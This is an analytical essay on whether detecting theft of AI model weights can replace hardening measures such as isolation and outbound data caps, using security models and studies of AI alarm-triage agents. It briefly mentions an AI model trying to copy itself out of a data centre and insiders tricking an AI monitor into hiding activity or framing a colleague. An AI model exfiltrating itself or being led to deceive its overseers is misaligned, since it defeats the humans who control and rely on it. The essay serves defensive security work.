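# Detection and hardening in protecting AI labs from theft: substitutes or complements?

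## What is being protected, and what "substitute" and "complement" mean

An AI lab can protect its models from theft in two ways. It can harden its systems with isolation, encryption and limits on outgoing data, so that a theft fails or takes longer whether or not anyone notices it. It can also get better at detecting a theft under way and stopping it. Every serious security team does some of both, but money, staff and researchers' tolerance for inconvenience are limited, so what a lab should buy next depends on how the two interact. They are substitutes if good detection makes hardening less necessary, in which case the lab can spare its researchers some of the restrictions. If detection works only when hardening is strong, they are complements, and a lab that economises on hardening wastes part of what it spends on detection.

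### Model weights and the people who want them

The main asset is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a task force on defending AI labs against states, described them as massive matrices stored mostly in data centres, with some copies then still on researchers' laptops. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study from which the field takes its security levels, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, which the stolen file may itself reveal. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words).

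Stealing weights means copying them, so the lab keeps its own file but has no access to the thief's copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that many of a model's safeguards are in the weights themselves, so a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The law offers a little help. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes in its work on openly released weights that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, to which a lab can send takedown requests. Such requests don't work against a government that has its own data centres.

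RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weights being deliberately stolen as of December 2025. Thefts may still have gone unnoticed, because a careful thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, and RAND observes that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

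The possible thieves range from hobbyists to intelligence services. RAND sorted them into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class that a lab at each level could likely stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints both scales, and the table condenses them.

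| Level | Attacker stopped | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
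| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's wording is less confident for SL5, the highest level. It requires that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but requires only that someone could plausibly claim this about an SL5 system.

An insider (third row) is someone who misuses their authorised access, or whose access an attacker controls. Thiergart argues that labs should also treat their own AI systems as a new type of insider, since a model might try to copy itself out of the data centre.

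Labs have not planned for every row. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which named criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees among the thieves to stop, but included state programmes only where they used broad, untargeted techniques. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the claim came from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it. However, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes a similar assessment, on the record, from Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August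 that its measures would not hold against sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers. The remedies Rosen lists are network isolation, supply-chain controls and tighter limits on staff access. These are all forms of hardening, and the newspaper warns that they could slow the development of models, which is why there is interest in whether better detection could replace them.

### Hardening, detection and response

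Hardening covers the measures that block, slow or limit a theft whether or not anyone notices it. One example is an outbound limit, a cap on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for labs that aim at the top security level, calls for building the cap into hardware so that it works "even if attempts go undetected". The cap slows exfiltration, the step in which a thief moves stolen data out of the owner's systems. Frontier models (the most capable of their time) take up terabytes, so a low enough cap makes the transfer uselessly slow. Much hardening works by lengthening the protection time, which is the time an attacker needs to complete the theft.

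Detection covers the measures that reveal an attack before, during or after it. At a lab this might be software that monitors the logs of every interaction with the weights and flags unusual ones, or a honeypot, which is a decoy that no honest employee has reason to touch. RAND lists both at SL3. Detection creates continuing work that hardening does not, because harmless events also set off alarms. The share of harmless events that trigger an alarm is called the false-positive rate, and even a low rate can create an unmanageable workload. If a lab logs a million harmless events a day and one in a thousand triggers an alarm, staff have a thousand false alarms to review each day.

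Response is what people or machines do after an alarm to stop the theft or limit the loss, such as cutting a connection, suspending an account or sending guards. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a rule from the US government's standard for rooms that hold classified material. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if the material lies in the open, and within 15 if it is in approved locked containers. An alarm that nobody responds to can protect only by deterring thieves who fear getting caught. Both the detection time (how long the defender takes to notice the attack) and the response time (how long the defender then takes to stop it) therefore matter.

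Some security measures count as both detection and hardening. The draft standard calls for tamper protection on AI accelerators, the chips that run the models, because the weights must be unencrypted there during computation. Sensors detect tampering, and the chip may respond by immediately erasing sensitive data. If it erases its encryption keys, a thief who takes the encrypted weights cannot read them. The same device therefore provides detection, an automatic response and a barrier. Requiring two authorised people to approve any critical operation on the weights also serves both purposes, since it blocks a lone insider and supplies a witness. Even fences are ambiguous, since Thiergart and colleagues describe the layers around a secure area as a way to raise the probability of *detecting* an intruder before he reaches it. Assigning each purchase in a budget to one category or the other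 is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but enough cases are clear for the distinction to be useful.

### Three questions behind one word

The question of whether detection can substitute for hardening may mean any of three things. Can a lab do less of one and keep the same protection by doing more of the other? Does doing more of one lower the value of an extra unit of the other? If detection gets cheaper, will the lab spend less on hardening? The answers can differ for the same lab, as a toy model shows.

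Suppose that every attempt to steal the weights takes a thief *h* months, and that the thief must make *d* attempts on average, because the lab's detection and response spoil the others just before they finish. Hardening raises *h*. Detection raises *d*. The average time to theft is then

protection = *h* × *d*.

A lab with *h* = 3 and *d* = 4 holds out for 12 months on average, and so does a lab with *h* = 2 and *d* = 6. The first lab can therefore give up one unit of hardening, add two units of detection, and be as safe as before. All the mixes of hardening and detection that give the same protection form the equal-protection curve, and on this curve one can replace the other. The rule for guards follows the same pattern, since a locked container gives them ten extra minutes. But each further unit of hardening the lab gives up takes more detection to replace. To go from *h* = 2 to *h* =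 1, the lab must raise *d* from 6 to 12, and no amount of detection makes up for an *h* of zero.

Sometimes neither measure can replace the other. If hardening closes one route to the weights and detection guards another, the thief takes the weaker route, so strengthening the other adds no protection. RAND makes the related point that extra investment against malicious code does not compensate for a gap in physical security or in defenses against spies.

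An extra unit of hardening adds more when there is more detection. With *d* = 4, raising *h* from 2 to 3 lengthens the time to theft from 8 months to 12, a gain of 4. With *d* = 6, the same step lengthens it from 12 months to 18, a gain of 6. The two are therefore complements in the strict sense, because more of one raises the value of an extra unit of the other. If more of one lowered that value, they would be substitutes. A lab can still swap hardening for detection along the curve, so people who argue over "substitutes" without saying which meaning they intend can both be right.

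Spending is different again, because it depends on prices and on what the lab is trying to achieve. Suppose a unit of hardening costs $12 million and a unit of detection $9 million. The cheapest way to reach 12 months is *h* = 3 and *d* = 4, with $36 million spent on each. Now suppose the price of detection drops to $4 million. If the lab still wants 12 months, its cheapest mix becomes *h* = 2 and *d* = 6, and its spending on hardening falls from $36 million to $24 million. If it instead keeps its old budget of $72 million, the best it can do is *h* = 3 and *d* = 9, which gives 27 months and leaves spending on hardening unchanged. If it aims for more than 27 months, it will spend more on hardening than before. So when a lab's hardening budget shrinks after it buys better monitoring, we can infer something about the lab's target but little about whether hardening and detection are complements.

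### What counts as protection

The second answer reverses if we measure protection by expected loss in money instead of time to theft, even with the same lab, thief and defences. Suppose the theft would cost the lab $720 million (an invented figure, like the others). The chance of theft in any given month is roughly one in *h* × *d*, so the expected monthly loss is about $720 million divided by *h* × *d*. With *d* = 4, raising *h* from 2 to 3 cuts that loss from $90 million to $60 million, saving $30 million. With *d* = 6, it cuts the loss from $60 million to $40 million, saving only $20 million. Better detection now makes hardening worth less, because a lab that is already fairly safe has a lower expected loss, and each further month of delay reduces the risk by less.

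A third measure is the chance of stopping the thief at all. If barriers stop half of all thieves and a response team catches half of those who get through, together they stop 75 per cent. Better barriers, which stop 60 per cent, raise the total to 80 per cent, a gain of 5 points; without a response team the gain would be 10. On this measure the two are substitutes, because the team would have caught half of the extra thieves anyway. In this example, though, the team's success rate does not depend on the barriers. If stronger barriers also slow down the thieves who get through, and the team needs that time to reach them, the two can be complements instead.

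Choosing a measure of security for model weights is partly a matter of judgement. A thief needs only one copy, which is a reason to measure the chance of stopping the theft altogether. But delay is also valuable, because a model that takes three years to steal may be out of date by then. Any argument about substitution should state which measure it uses.

There are three competing views of how detection and hardening relate. The first is that better detection lets a lab harden less, which keeps its researchers productive. The second is that each needs the other, because an alarm is useful only while barriers are still delaying the thief, and barriers eventually fail if nobody responds. The third is that hardening must hold even when detection fails, because the most capable attackers are the most likely to go unnoticed and a lab cannot recall a stolen copy.

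They disagree on four points. The first is whether the alarm comes before the weights are gone. The second is how much a thief can get out unnoticed once the lab limits and checks its outbound traffic. The third is where attackers turn when a lab with a fixed budget strengthens one side of its defenses at the expense of the other. The fourth is whether the reasoning still holds for insiders and for algorithmic secrets, the know-how behind the models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a person can pass on some of these secrets in a short conversation.

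## The case that better detection lets a lab harden less

The idea that fast reactions can make up for weak walls is older than today's AI labs. Winn Schwartau, an American security consultant, called it time-based security and gave an account of it in *Time-based security explained* (1998). His rule is that a system is secure if

protection time > detection time + response time.

Each minute that a lab saves in noticing or stopping an intruder lets it do without a minute of delay from its barriers. Suppose an intruder needs 60 minutes to reach the data, and the defenders notice him after 10 minutes and need another 20 to stop him. They have 30 minutes to spare, so they could remove some barriers and still stop him. If they noticed him after 5 minutes, they could also remove barriers that delay him by another 5 minutes.

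This trade-off is more favorable than in the toy model, where each further unit of hardening took more detection to replace. Here, each minute the defenders save always replaces one minute of delay from hardening, so the equal-protection curve is a straight line, at least until the defenders can't get any faster.

### Timing the defenders instead of testing the walls

Schwartau preferred speed because he thought nobody could measure the strength of a network's barriers. In a later article for Cyber Defense Magazine, he compares networks with bank vaults. Engineers can measure how long a torch of a given temperature takes to burn through a vault's wall, but they can't do the same for a network, because it changes constantly and new flaws in its software come to light every day. Administrators also install controls wrongly, or forget to switch them back on after maintenance. A test of the barriers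 is therefore valid only at the moment it is run. But a company can time its detection and reaction. Schwartau (2000) wrote in Times Higher Education that a company that speeds these up can "rely less on the unmeasurable protection process".

For planning purposes he goes further and sets the protection time to zero. The exposure time, during which the intruder can do as he likes, is then the detection time plus the response time. In one example, software detects an attack on a network in 10 seconds. It takes 2 minutes to notify the person on duty, who needs 5 minutes to get to a computer and 2 more to fix the problem. The exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the company has to ask how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

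Better detection may let a lab harden less against theft of model weights, because the files are so large that copying them takes time. Copying 2 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes. If the lab cuts the thief off after 9 minutes and 10 seconds, he leaves with about a third of the file, and the lab has had that time to respond without building any barrier. But at 100 gigabits per second, he would finish in under 3 minutes. A lab that relies on the size of its weights therefore also relies on slow connections, and capping their speed is a form of hardening.

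The argument from measurement is weaker than it looks. A lab can time its response in drills, but it can record a detection time only for the attacks it detects. Intruders nobody notices are left out of the average, so it understates how long detection takes. Schwartau's figure of 10 seconds applies to software that can detect any *known* attack. If a thief uses a new method, a lab can measure its detection no better than its hardening.

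### Why prevention is worth less when detection is good

With Schwartau's rule a lab can work out whether it is safe, but not what an extra unit of hardening is worth. For that it needs a model of losses, such as the one that Laube and Böhme (2015) built in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*. In their model a firm spends *x* on prevention, which covers firewalls and the search for security flaws, and *d* on detection. Its expected loss is

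*P*(*x*) × [*D*(*d*) × *q*₁ + (1 − *D*(*d*)) × *q*₃].

The chance of a breach, *P*, falls as the firm spends more on prevention. The chance that the firm detects a breach once it has happened, *D*, rises with spending on detection. A detected breach costs *q*₁ and a missed one costs *q*₃. Laube and Böhme assume that *q*₃ is much larger because an unnoticed intruder can compromise large parts of the network.

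The expression in square brackets is the average cost of a breach. Collecting its terms gives *q*₃ − *D*(*d*) × (*q*₃ − *q*₁). A breach costs the firm *q*₃ unless the firm detects it, which saves *q*₃ − *q*₁.

Now let the firm spend a little more on prevention. The chance of a breach changes by *P*′(*x*), the slope of *P*, which is negative. For each extra unit of spending the firm saves

−*P*′(*x*) × [*q*₃ − *D*(*d*) × (*q*₃ − *q*₁)].

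If the firm also improves its detection, *D* rises, the bracket shrinks and nothing else in the expression changes. The saving from prevention therefore changes, per unit of spending on detection, by

*P*′(*x*) × *D*′(*d*) × (*q*₃ − *q*₁).

This is negative because *P*′ is negative and the other two factors are positive. Extra prevention is worth less when detection is better, so the two are substitutes in the strict sense. Preventing a breach saves the firm the loss it would have suffered, and good detection has already made that loss smaller.

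Suppose, for illustration, that an unnoticed theft of the weights causes a loss of 1, and a detected one causes a loss of 0.1 because the response stops it early. The lab will accept an expected loss of 0.05. If it has no detection, every breach causes a loss of 1, so it must keep the chance of a breach down to 5 per cent. If it detects half of all breaches, the average loss per breach is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and the lab can allow a chance of 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1 per cent. If it detects nine in ten, the average loss falls to 0.19 and the allowed chance rises to 26 per cent, about five times what the lab could allow with no detection.

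But suppose the weights are already gone when the alarm sounds. A detected theft then does as much damage as a missed one, so *q*₁ = *q*₃ = 1, and the average loss per breach is 1 whatever share of breaches the lab detects. The allowed chance stays at 5 per cent. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the response prevents half the loss.

| Share of breaches detected | Allowed chance of a breach if *q*₁ = 0.1 | If *q*₁ = 0.5 | If *q*₁ = 1 |
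|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half | 9.1% | 6.7% | 5% |
| Nine in ten | 26% | 9.1% | 5% |

Laube and Böhme also estimated their model for an ordinary company. They set the cost of a missed breach at half of the company's budget and the direct cost of a detected one at 0.9 per cent of it, and they assumed that a dollar achieves somewhat more in detection than in prevention. Under these assumptions, the most profitable plan is to spend 15.1 per cent of the budget on detection and only 1.3 per cent on prevention. This result strongly favours detection, but there are two reasons not to apply it to an AI lab.

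With these figures, the plan leaves the company with a 93 per cent chance of a breach, and the company detects only a little over half of its breaches. A retailer may be able to accept that, but a lab whose weights would be lost for good probably can't.

The result is also sensitive to the model's inputs. Had the company spent 16.6 per cent of its budget on prevention and nothing on detection, its profit would have been only 0.3 per cent lower. Laube and Böhme give each kind of spending a productivity score, 250 for detection and 200 for prevention. If we lower the detection score to 220, the best plan is to spend nothing on detection. When two things are such close substitutes, a small change in what they cost or achieve can move almost the entire budget from one to the other. That supports the prediction that cheaper detection will displace hardening, but it also means that the predicted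 mix is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. Laube and Böhme concede that productivity is notoriously hard to estimate, and they found no empirical studies of what undetected breaches cost.

They built the model to study laws that require firms to report breaches to an authority, which can then advise and warn other firms. They find that firms under such a law spend more on detection and less on prevention than would be best for all of them together, although their profits can still rise if the authority uses the reports well.

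The model also leaves out false alarms and the time employees spend investigating them. Its only cost of detection is what the company pays for it.

### What isolation does to research

Hardening also causes losses that don't appear in a security budget, because isolating the weights slows down the researchers who work with them all the time. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a security measure is "simply untenable" for a company with close competitors if it slows research or product development by, say, 50 per cent, or annoys researchers so much that they leave for a rival. Detection software that reads logs in the background interferes much less with researchers' work.

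We can add this cost to the toy model. Hardening cost $12 million a unit there and detection cost $9 million, and the cheapest way to hold out for 12 months was three units of hardening and four of detection. Suppose each unit of hardening also causes $15 million worth of research delays. Each unit then costs $27 million in total, and the cheapest mix becomes two units of hardening and six of detection. The lab is as safe as before, and its researchers face fewer restrictions.

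This is a good argument against measures that greatly slow research, but not against all hardening. Some barriers, such as a limit on outbound data that normal work never reaches, hardly affect researchers. And monitoring can itself slow them down, for example when a suspicious command can't run until a colleague approves it.

### AI as the watchman

The main expense of detection is paying people to investigate alarms. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes using AI agents for this work, says there are often tens of thousands of alarms a day. It cites studies in which close to 99 per cent of them were false, although recent industry reports put the share at 40 to 45 per cent. If AI could investigate these alarms, detection would become much cheaper.

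Buck Shlegeris (2024) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this case in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. He reasons that by the time the security of weights is crucial, labs will by assumption have powerful AI to help with it. An AI would read each command an employee typed, along with its context, before the command ran. It would block very suspicious commands and alert a colleague, and let slightly odd ones run but flag them for later review. No company could afford to have a second person check every command. Shlegeris concentrates on insiders because most outside attackers begin by gaining the ability to impersonate an insider. He expects that such methods could "drastically reduce the risk of insiders exfiltrating substantial amounts of data", but he is very unsure whether they would radically reduce the overall risk.

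However, some of his proposals are for hardening rather than detection. He would have AI carry out sensitive tasks so that employees no longer need the access, and write the detailed permission rules that people find too tedious to maintain. AI may therefore make both detection and hardening cheaper, and a lab has a reason to shift towards detection only if detection gets cheaper faster.

Several readers objected. One pointed out that an AI can examine only what a company records, and that recording everything is expensive. Many organisations don't monitor their DNS traffic (the look-ups that translate web names into addresses) because it produces so many log entries, and an employee who knows that one command line is monitored can use another. A second reader feared that the monitor would become the attacker's best target. An insider who found the right wording could trick it into concealing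 his activity, or even into fabricating evidence against a colleague who grew suspicious. Shlegeris had anticipated part of this. An insider can't easily practise on the lab's own monitor, because the lab may catch and dismiss him after one failed attempt. The lab can also withhold from the monitor any text that a suspect could have written, though this would work much better for an AI that examines patterns of network traffic than for one that has to read commands.

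In 2024 Shlegeris wrote that labs had no plans for such measures. At least one lab now seems to have them. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's goals, includes keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for insider threats.

Experiments have now also tested how well AI sorts real alarms from false ones. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed the records of a four-day attack scenario and gave AI agents 1,247 alarms from it, 225 of them from the attack. For each alarm, an agent searched the logs, then either dismissed the alarm or passed it to a human analyst. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so current models may well do better. In each of five common set-ups, they dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the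 attack alarms. They often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. In one set-up, the agent dismissed 98.6 per cent of the attack alarms when its searches had found nothing, against 30.3 per cent when they had found something. Asking an agent to review its own decisions didn't help. In another set-up, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

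The researchers then divided the work among three agents. The first proposes a verdict, the second challenges it without seeing the first's reasoning, and the third decides, with stricter requirements for dismissing an alarm than for passing it on. This system missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alarms and wrongly passed on 12 of the 1,022 harmless alarms. Each alarm cost about $0.11 and took about 12.7 seconds to process. At these rates, the lab in the earlier example, with a thousand false alarms a day, would pay about $110 a day and leave about a dozen false alarms for its staff.

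However, 220 of the 225 attack alarms came from two kinds of automated website scanning, which is noisy and repetitive. The system missed four of the other five. Tsegai and colleagues note that five alarms are too few to draw conclusions from, but a spy who wants model weights has little reason to behave like a website scanner. In a second scenario, whose attacks ranged from scanning to data exfiltration, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alarms, a slightly smaller share than in the first. The researchers don't break that result down by type of attack.

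Other tests also find that AI is about as good as human analysts at this task, or better. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1 per cent of true attacks and 73.4 per cent of false alarms. Experienced analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85 to 90 per cent of true attacks and 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. Accuracy depends heavily on the model. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 97.1 per cent of 35 alarms, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini managed 51.4 per cent. However, the set included only five true attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them.

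The best evidence on how people work with such a system comes from Microsoft's randomised trial of its own agent, which sorts the suspicious emails that employees report. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) assigned 167 security analysts to work with or without the agent. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mostly because they no longer had to look at emails it had cleared. Bono also attached a false all-clear to some malicious emails to test what happens when the agent is wrong. Analysts who saw the all-clear missed 46 per cent of these emails, compared with 17 per cent for analysts without the agent. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard against the agent's mistakes than it seems.

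In all of these tests, the work begins with an alarm or an employee's report. AI that sorts alarms lets a lab make its sensors more sensitive, since false alarms take so little effort to handle, and this may help the lab catch more thieves. But it doesn't help against a theft that triggers no alarm even at the higher sensitivity.

### What the case depends on

A lab that wants to harden less needs a response that works. Suppose it detects nine in ten breaches, but its response succeeds only half the time and a failed response saves nothing. It then averts the larger loss in only 45 per cent of breaches. With *q*₁ at 0.1, the highest chance of a breach it can accept drops from 26 per cent to 8.4 per cent.

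Schwartau calls reaction the most critical part of his method and says it is completely overlooked. He says it sometimes takes as long as 64 hours to notify the right person, and he has seen companies come almost to a halt during an attack because they had no procedures for responding. He wants companies to agree in advance on what the administrator will do when a given alarm sounds, and to have the administrator act before calling management and the lawyers.

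The lab could go further and let AI cut the connection automatically. If the investigation takes 13 seconds and nobody has to get to a computer, the 9 minutes and 10 seconds in Schwartau's example would fall to perhaps half a minute. But every false alarm that the AI mistook for an attack would interrupt somebody's work. At the rate Tsegai and colleagues measured, a lab with a thousand false alarms a day would have about a dozen of these interruptions, and would lose some of the research time it had saved on isolation. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions, which would protect research from some mistaken interruptions but slow the response to a thief.

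The case also requires that detection can still reduce the loss. Even a late alarm has some value because it allows takedown requests, but if the thief is a state with its own data centres, a late alarm leaves *q*₁ close to *q*₃. A lab that believes it will catch nine thieves in ten early might relax its hardening until the chance of a breach is 26 per cent. If the alarms in fact come after the weights have left, its expected loss is 26 per cent instead of the 5 per cent it meant to accept.

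## The case that detection and hardening need each other

People who guard nuclear material use alarms and barriers together. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, describes protection in its handbook for nuclear sites as one system with three functions. Sensors and staff detect the intruder, barriers delay him, and guards respond. Guards need detection to know that there is an intruder, and barriers to give them time to reach him before he finishes. The handbook assumes that an intruder can eventually defeat any barrier, so barriers without guards only postpone the theft.

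If AI labs resemble nuclear sites in this respect, a lab that hardens less because it has good alarms makes those alarms less useful.

### Delay counts only after the first alarm

According to the IAEA, a barrier helps the guards only if it delays the intruder after someone has detected him. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military design handbook, likewise lets designers count the time an intruder needs to break through a barrier only if the site detects him before he gets through. Suppose a wall takes 30 minutes to cut through. If the only sensor is on the inside, the wall gives the guards no extra time to respond. Moving the sensor to the outside gives them 30 minutes.

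Security planners therefore work backwards from the end of the theft. *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training module on a method that several US agencies use, gives an example in which the guards need 100 seconds to respond. The thief's last four steps are to free the material from its tie-downs (60 seconds), leave by an emergency exit (10), cross to the fence (30) and climb over it (10), which takes 110 seconds. If the alarm sounds as he starts on the tie-downs, the guards arrive with 10 seconds to spare. If it sounds when he reaches the exit, he needs just 50 more seconds, so they arrive too late. The module's term for the last moment when an alarm is still useful is the "critical detection point."

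A longer example in the module shows how little an alarm or a barrier may achieve alone. Five armed attackers use a ladder to climb a fence without touching its sensors, blast through two doors, take two containers and leave. The raid takes 155 seconds, and the guards need 140 seconds to respond. Experts rate each step of the raid on four points: whether the site detects the attackers, whether someone confirms the alarm is genuine, whether the guards arrive in time, and whether they win. Each step's score is the lowest of its four ratings, and the site's score is that of its best step, which here is "very low".

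The site then adds cameras, a second door inside the entrance and restraints on the containers. The raid takes 240 seconds and the score rises to "very high". Under the module's scoring rule, the cameras alone would have left the score at "very low", because the guards would still have arrived too late. The door and restraints alone would have raised it only to "low", because without cameras the staff could not have confirmed the alarm quickly.

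This result comes partly from the scoring rule, which rates each step by its lowest rating, so improving any other rating cannot raise the score. A probabilistic model can show how much each improvement helps.

### Sandia's formula

*EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced such a model, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, at Sandia Laboratories, which does security research for the US government. The model estimates the chance that guards reach an intruder on a particular route before he finishes, and is simple enough to run on a pocket calculator. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) sets out the mathematics and two worked examples.

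Suppose there are three sensors along the route. Let *A*₁ be the chance that the first sensor detects the intruder and its alarm gets through to the guards. Let *R*₁ be the chance that guards who receive this alarm arrive in time. With *A*₂, *R*₂, *A*₃ and *R*₃ defined in the same way for the other sensors, the chance of interruption is

*A*₁*R*₁ + (1 − *A*₁)*A*₂*R*₂ + (1 − *A*₁)(1 − *A*₂)*A*₃*R*₃.

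The first term covers intruders who set off the first alarm. The second covers those who get past the first sensor but set off the second alarm, and the third covers those who set off only the last. In each term, the formula multiplies the chance of an alarm by the chance that the guards can still act on it.

*R* depends on the guards' margin, *m*, which is the average time the intruder still needs when the alarm sounds, minus the guards' average response time. Both times vary, so Bennett and Sasser treat them as normally distributed and use the approximation

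*R* = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7*m*/*s*)),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the margin. If the guards on average arrive just as the intruder finishes, *m* is zero and *R* is one half. *R* approaches 1 when they have plenty of time and 0 when they are much too late.

In the first example, a saboteur wants to reach a vital component inside a building. He spends 2 minutes getting through the boundary fence and 2 minutes crossing open ground, where a camera system has a 0.3 chance of detecting him halfway. A locked door then delays him for 3 minutes, and a sensor has a 0.97 chance of detecting him as he gets through it. He spends half a minute in a corridor, then another 3 minutes getting through a second locked door with an equally good sensor. The component is then 6 seconds away. The guards need 4 minutes on average to respond, and each alarm has a 0.9 chance of reaching them.

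When the cameras detect the saboteur, he still needs 7.6 minutes, so the guards have 3.6 minutes to spare and *R*₁ is practically 1. When the sensor on the first door detects him, he needs 3.6 minutes, and the guards will on average be 0.4 minutes late. They still arrive in time in about 13 per cent of cases, because the times vary. The sensor on the second door gives them 6 seconds, which is useless. Multiplying each sensor's detection chance by 0.9 gives *A*₁ = 0.27 and *A*₂ = 0.873. The chance of interruption is therefore

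0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.873 × 0.13 ≈ 0.35.

The two door sensors almost never miss, but together they add only 8 percentage points to what a poor camera system achieves alone.

Bennett and Sasser worked out the first three rows of the table below. The last three rows are new calculations with their formula.

| Change to the site | Chance of interrupting the saboteur |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Cameras detect with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3 | 0.75 |
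| Guards need 2 minutes instead of 4 | 0.91 |
| Second door takes 6 minutes instead of 3 | 0.91 |
| Outer fence takes 20 minutes instead of 2 | 0.35 |
| No sensors | 0 |

### What can replace what

A slower door can make up for a slower response. The formula uses only the difference between the intruder's remaining time and the response time, so adding 2 minutes to the second door has the same effect as cutting the response time by 2 minutes. This is the minute-for-minute exchange of time-based security, but it holds only for delay after an alarm. The extra 18 minutes at the fence pass before anyone knows the saboteur is there. In Schwartau's rule, they would add equally to the protection time and the detection time, and so cancel out.

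In this model, delay can't replace detection, because without sensors every term in the formula is zero. Whether a door and a sensor are complements in the strict sense depends on where they are placed. The first door's sensor and the second door are strong complements. If the second door takes 3 minutes to get through, the sensor adds 8 percentage points to the chance of interruption. If the door takes 6 minutes, the same sensor adds 64 points, because the guards then have time to act on its alarm.

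By contrast, a slower second door makes the cameras less valuable. Raising their detection chance from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 40 points when the door takes 3 minutes, but only 6 points when it takes 6 minutes. The slower door gives the guards time to respond to the first door's alarm, so the site depends less on the cameras' earlier one. A lab can therefore spend less on its outermost alarms if it has a reliable alarm further in with enough delay behind it. But removing the delay behind its last reliable alarm would make that alarm nearly worthless.

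The position of a barrier can matter more than its strength. If the site in the example put a 5-minute barrier between the last sensor and the component, the guards could use all three alarms, and the chance of interruption would rise from 0.35 to 0.99. A lab does the opposite if it makes staff accounts very hard to take over but sets its first alarm on the server that holds the weights. A thief may spend months on the accounts, but this gives responders no extra time because no alarm has gone off yet.

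### Hardening makes alarms more credible

Under the IAEA's definition, detection is complete only when someone has assessed the alarm and found it genuine. An alarm that staff don't believe gives no protection, however good the sensor is. Hardening can make alarms easier to believe by reducing the number of harmless events that could set them off.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains the statistical reason with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives outnumber true ones. People who overlook how rare the disease is commit the base-rate fallacy.

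The same calculation applies to a lab's alarms. Suppose 10 malicious events occur each day, and a detector flags 99 per cent of them and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It raises an average of 9.9 genuine alarms a day. If there are also a million harmless events a day, it raises 1,000 false alarms, and about 1 per cent of all alarms are genuine. With 10,000 harmless events, it raises 10 false alarms, and about 50 per cent of all alarms are genuine. To reach 50 per cent with a million harmless events, the lab would need a false-positive rate a hundred times lower.

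Axelsson's example is a small network that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving ten records. Even a detector that catches every malicious record would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be genuine. He doubts that detectors can reach the lower rate while catching at least half of the attacks. He also expects staff who see mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all of them. He notes that burglars have long had a similar reason to tackle electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false ones.

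Physical security has the same problem, because wind, rain and wildlife can set off sensors. The IAEA lists three remedies. A site can remove the cause of the false alarms, for example by putting up fences to stop loose vegetation blowing past the sensors, or by clearing a strip to keep people and animals away. It can also make the sensors less sensitive, or filter the alarms, for example by requiring two different sensors to agree. Removing the cause doesn't make the sensors miss more intruders, but the other two remedies do. If two sensors each independently detect 90 per cent of intruders, both will detect the same intruder only 81 per cent of the time.

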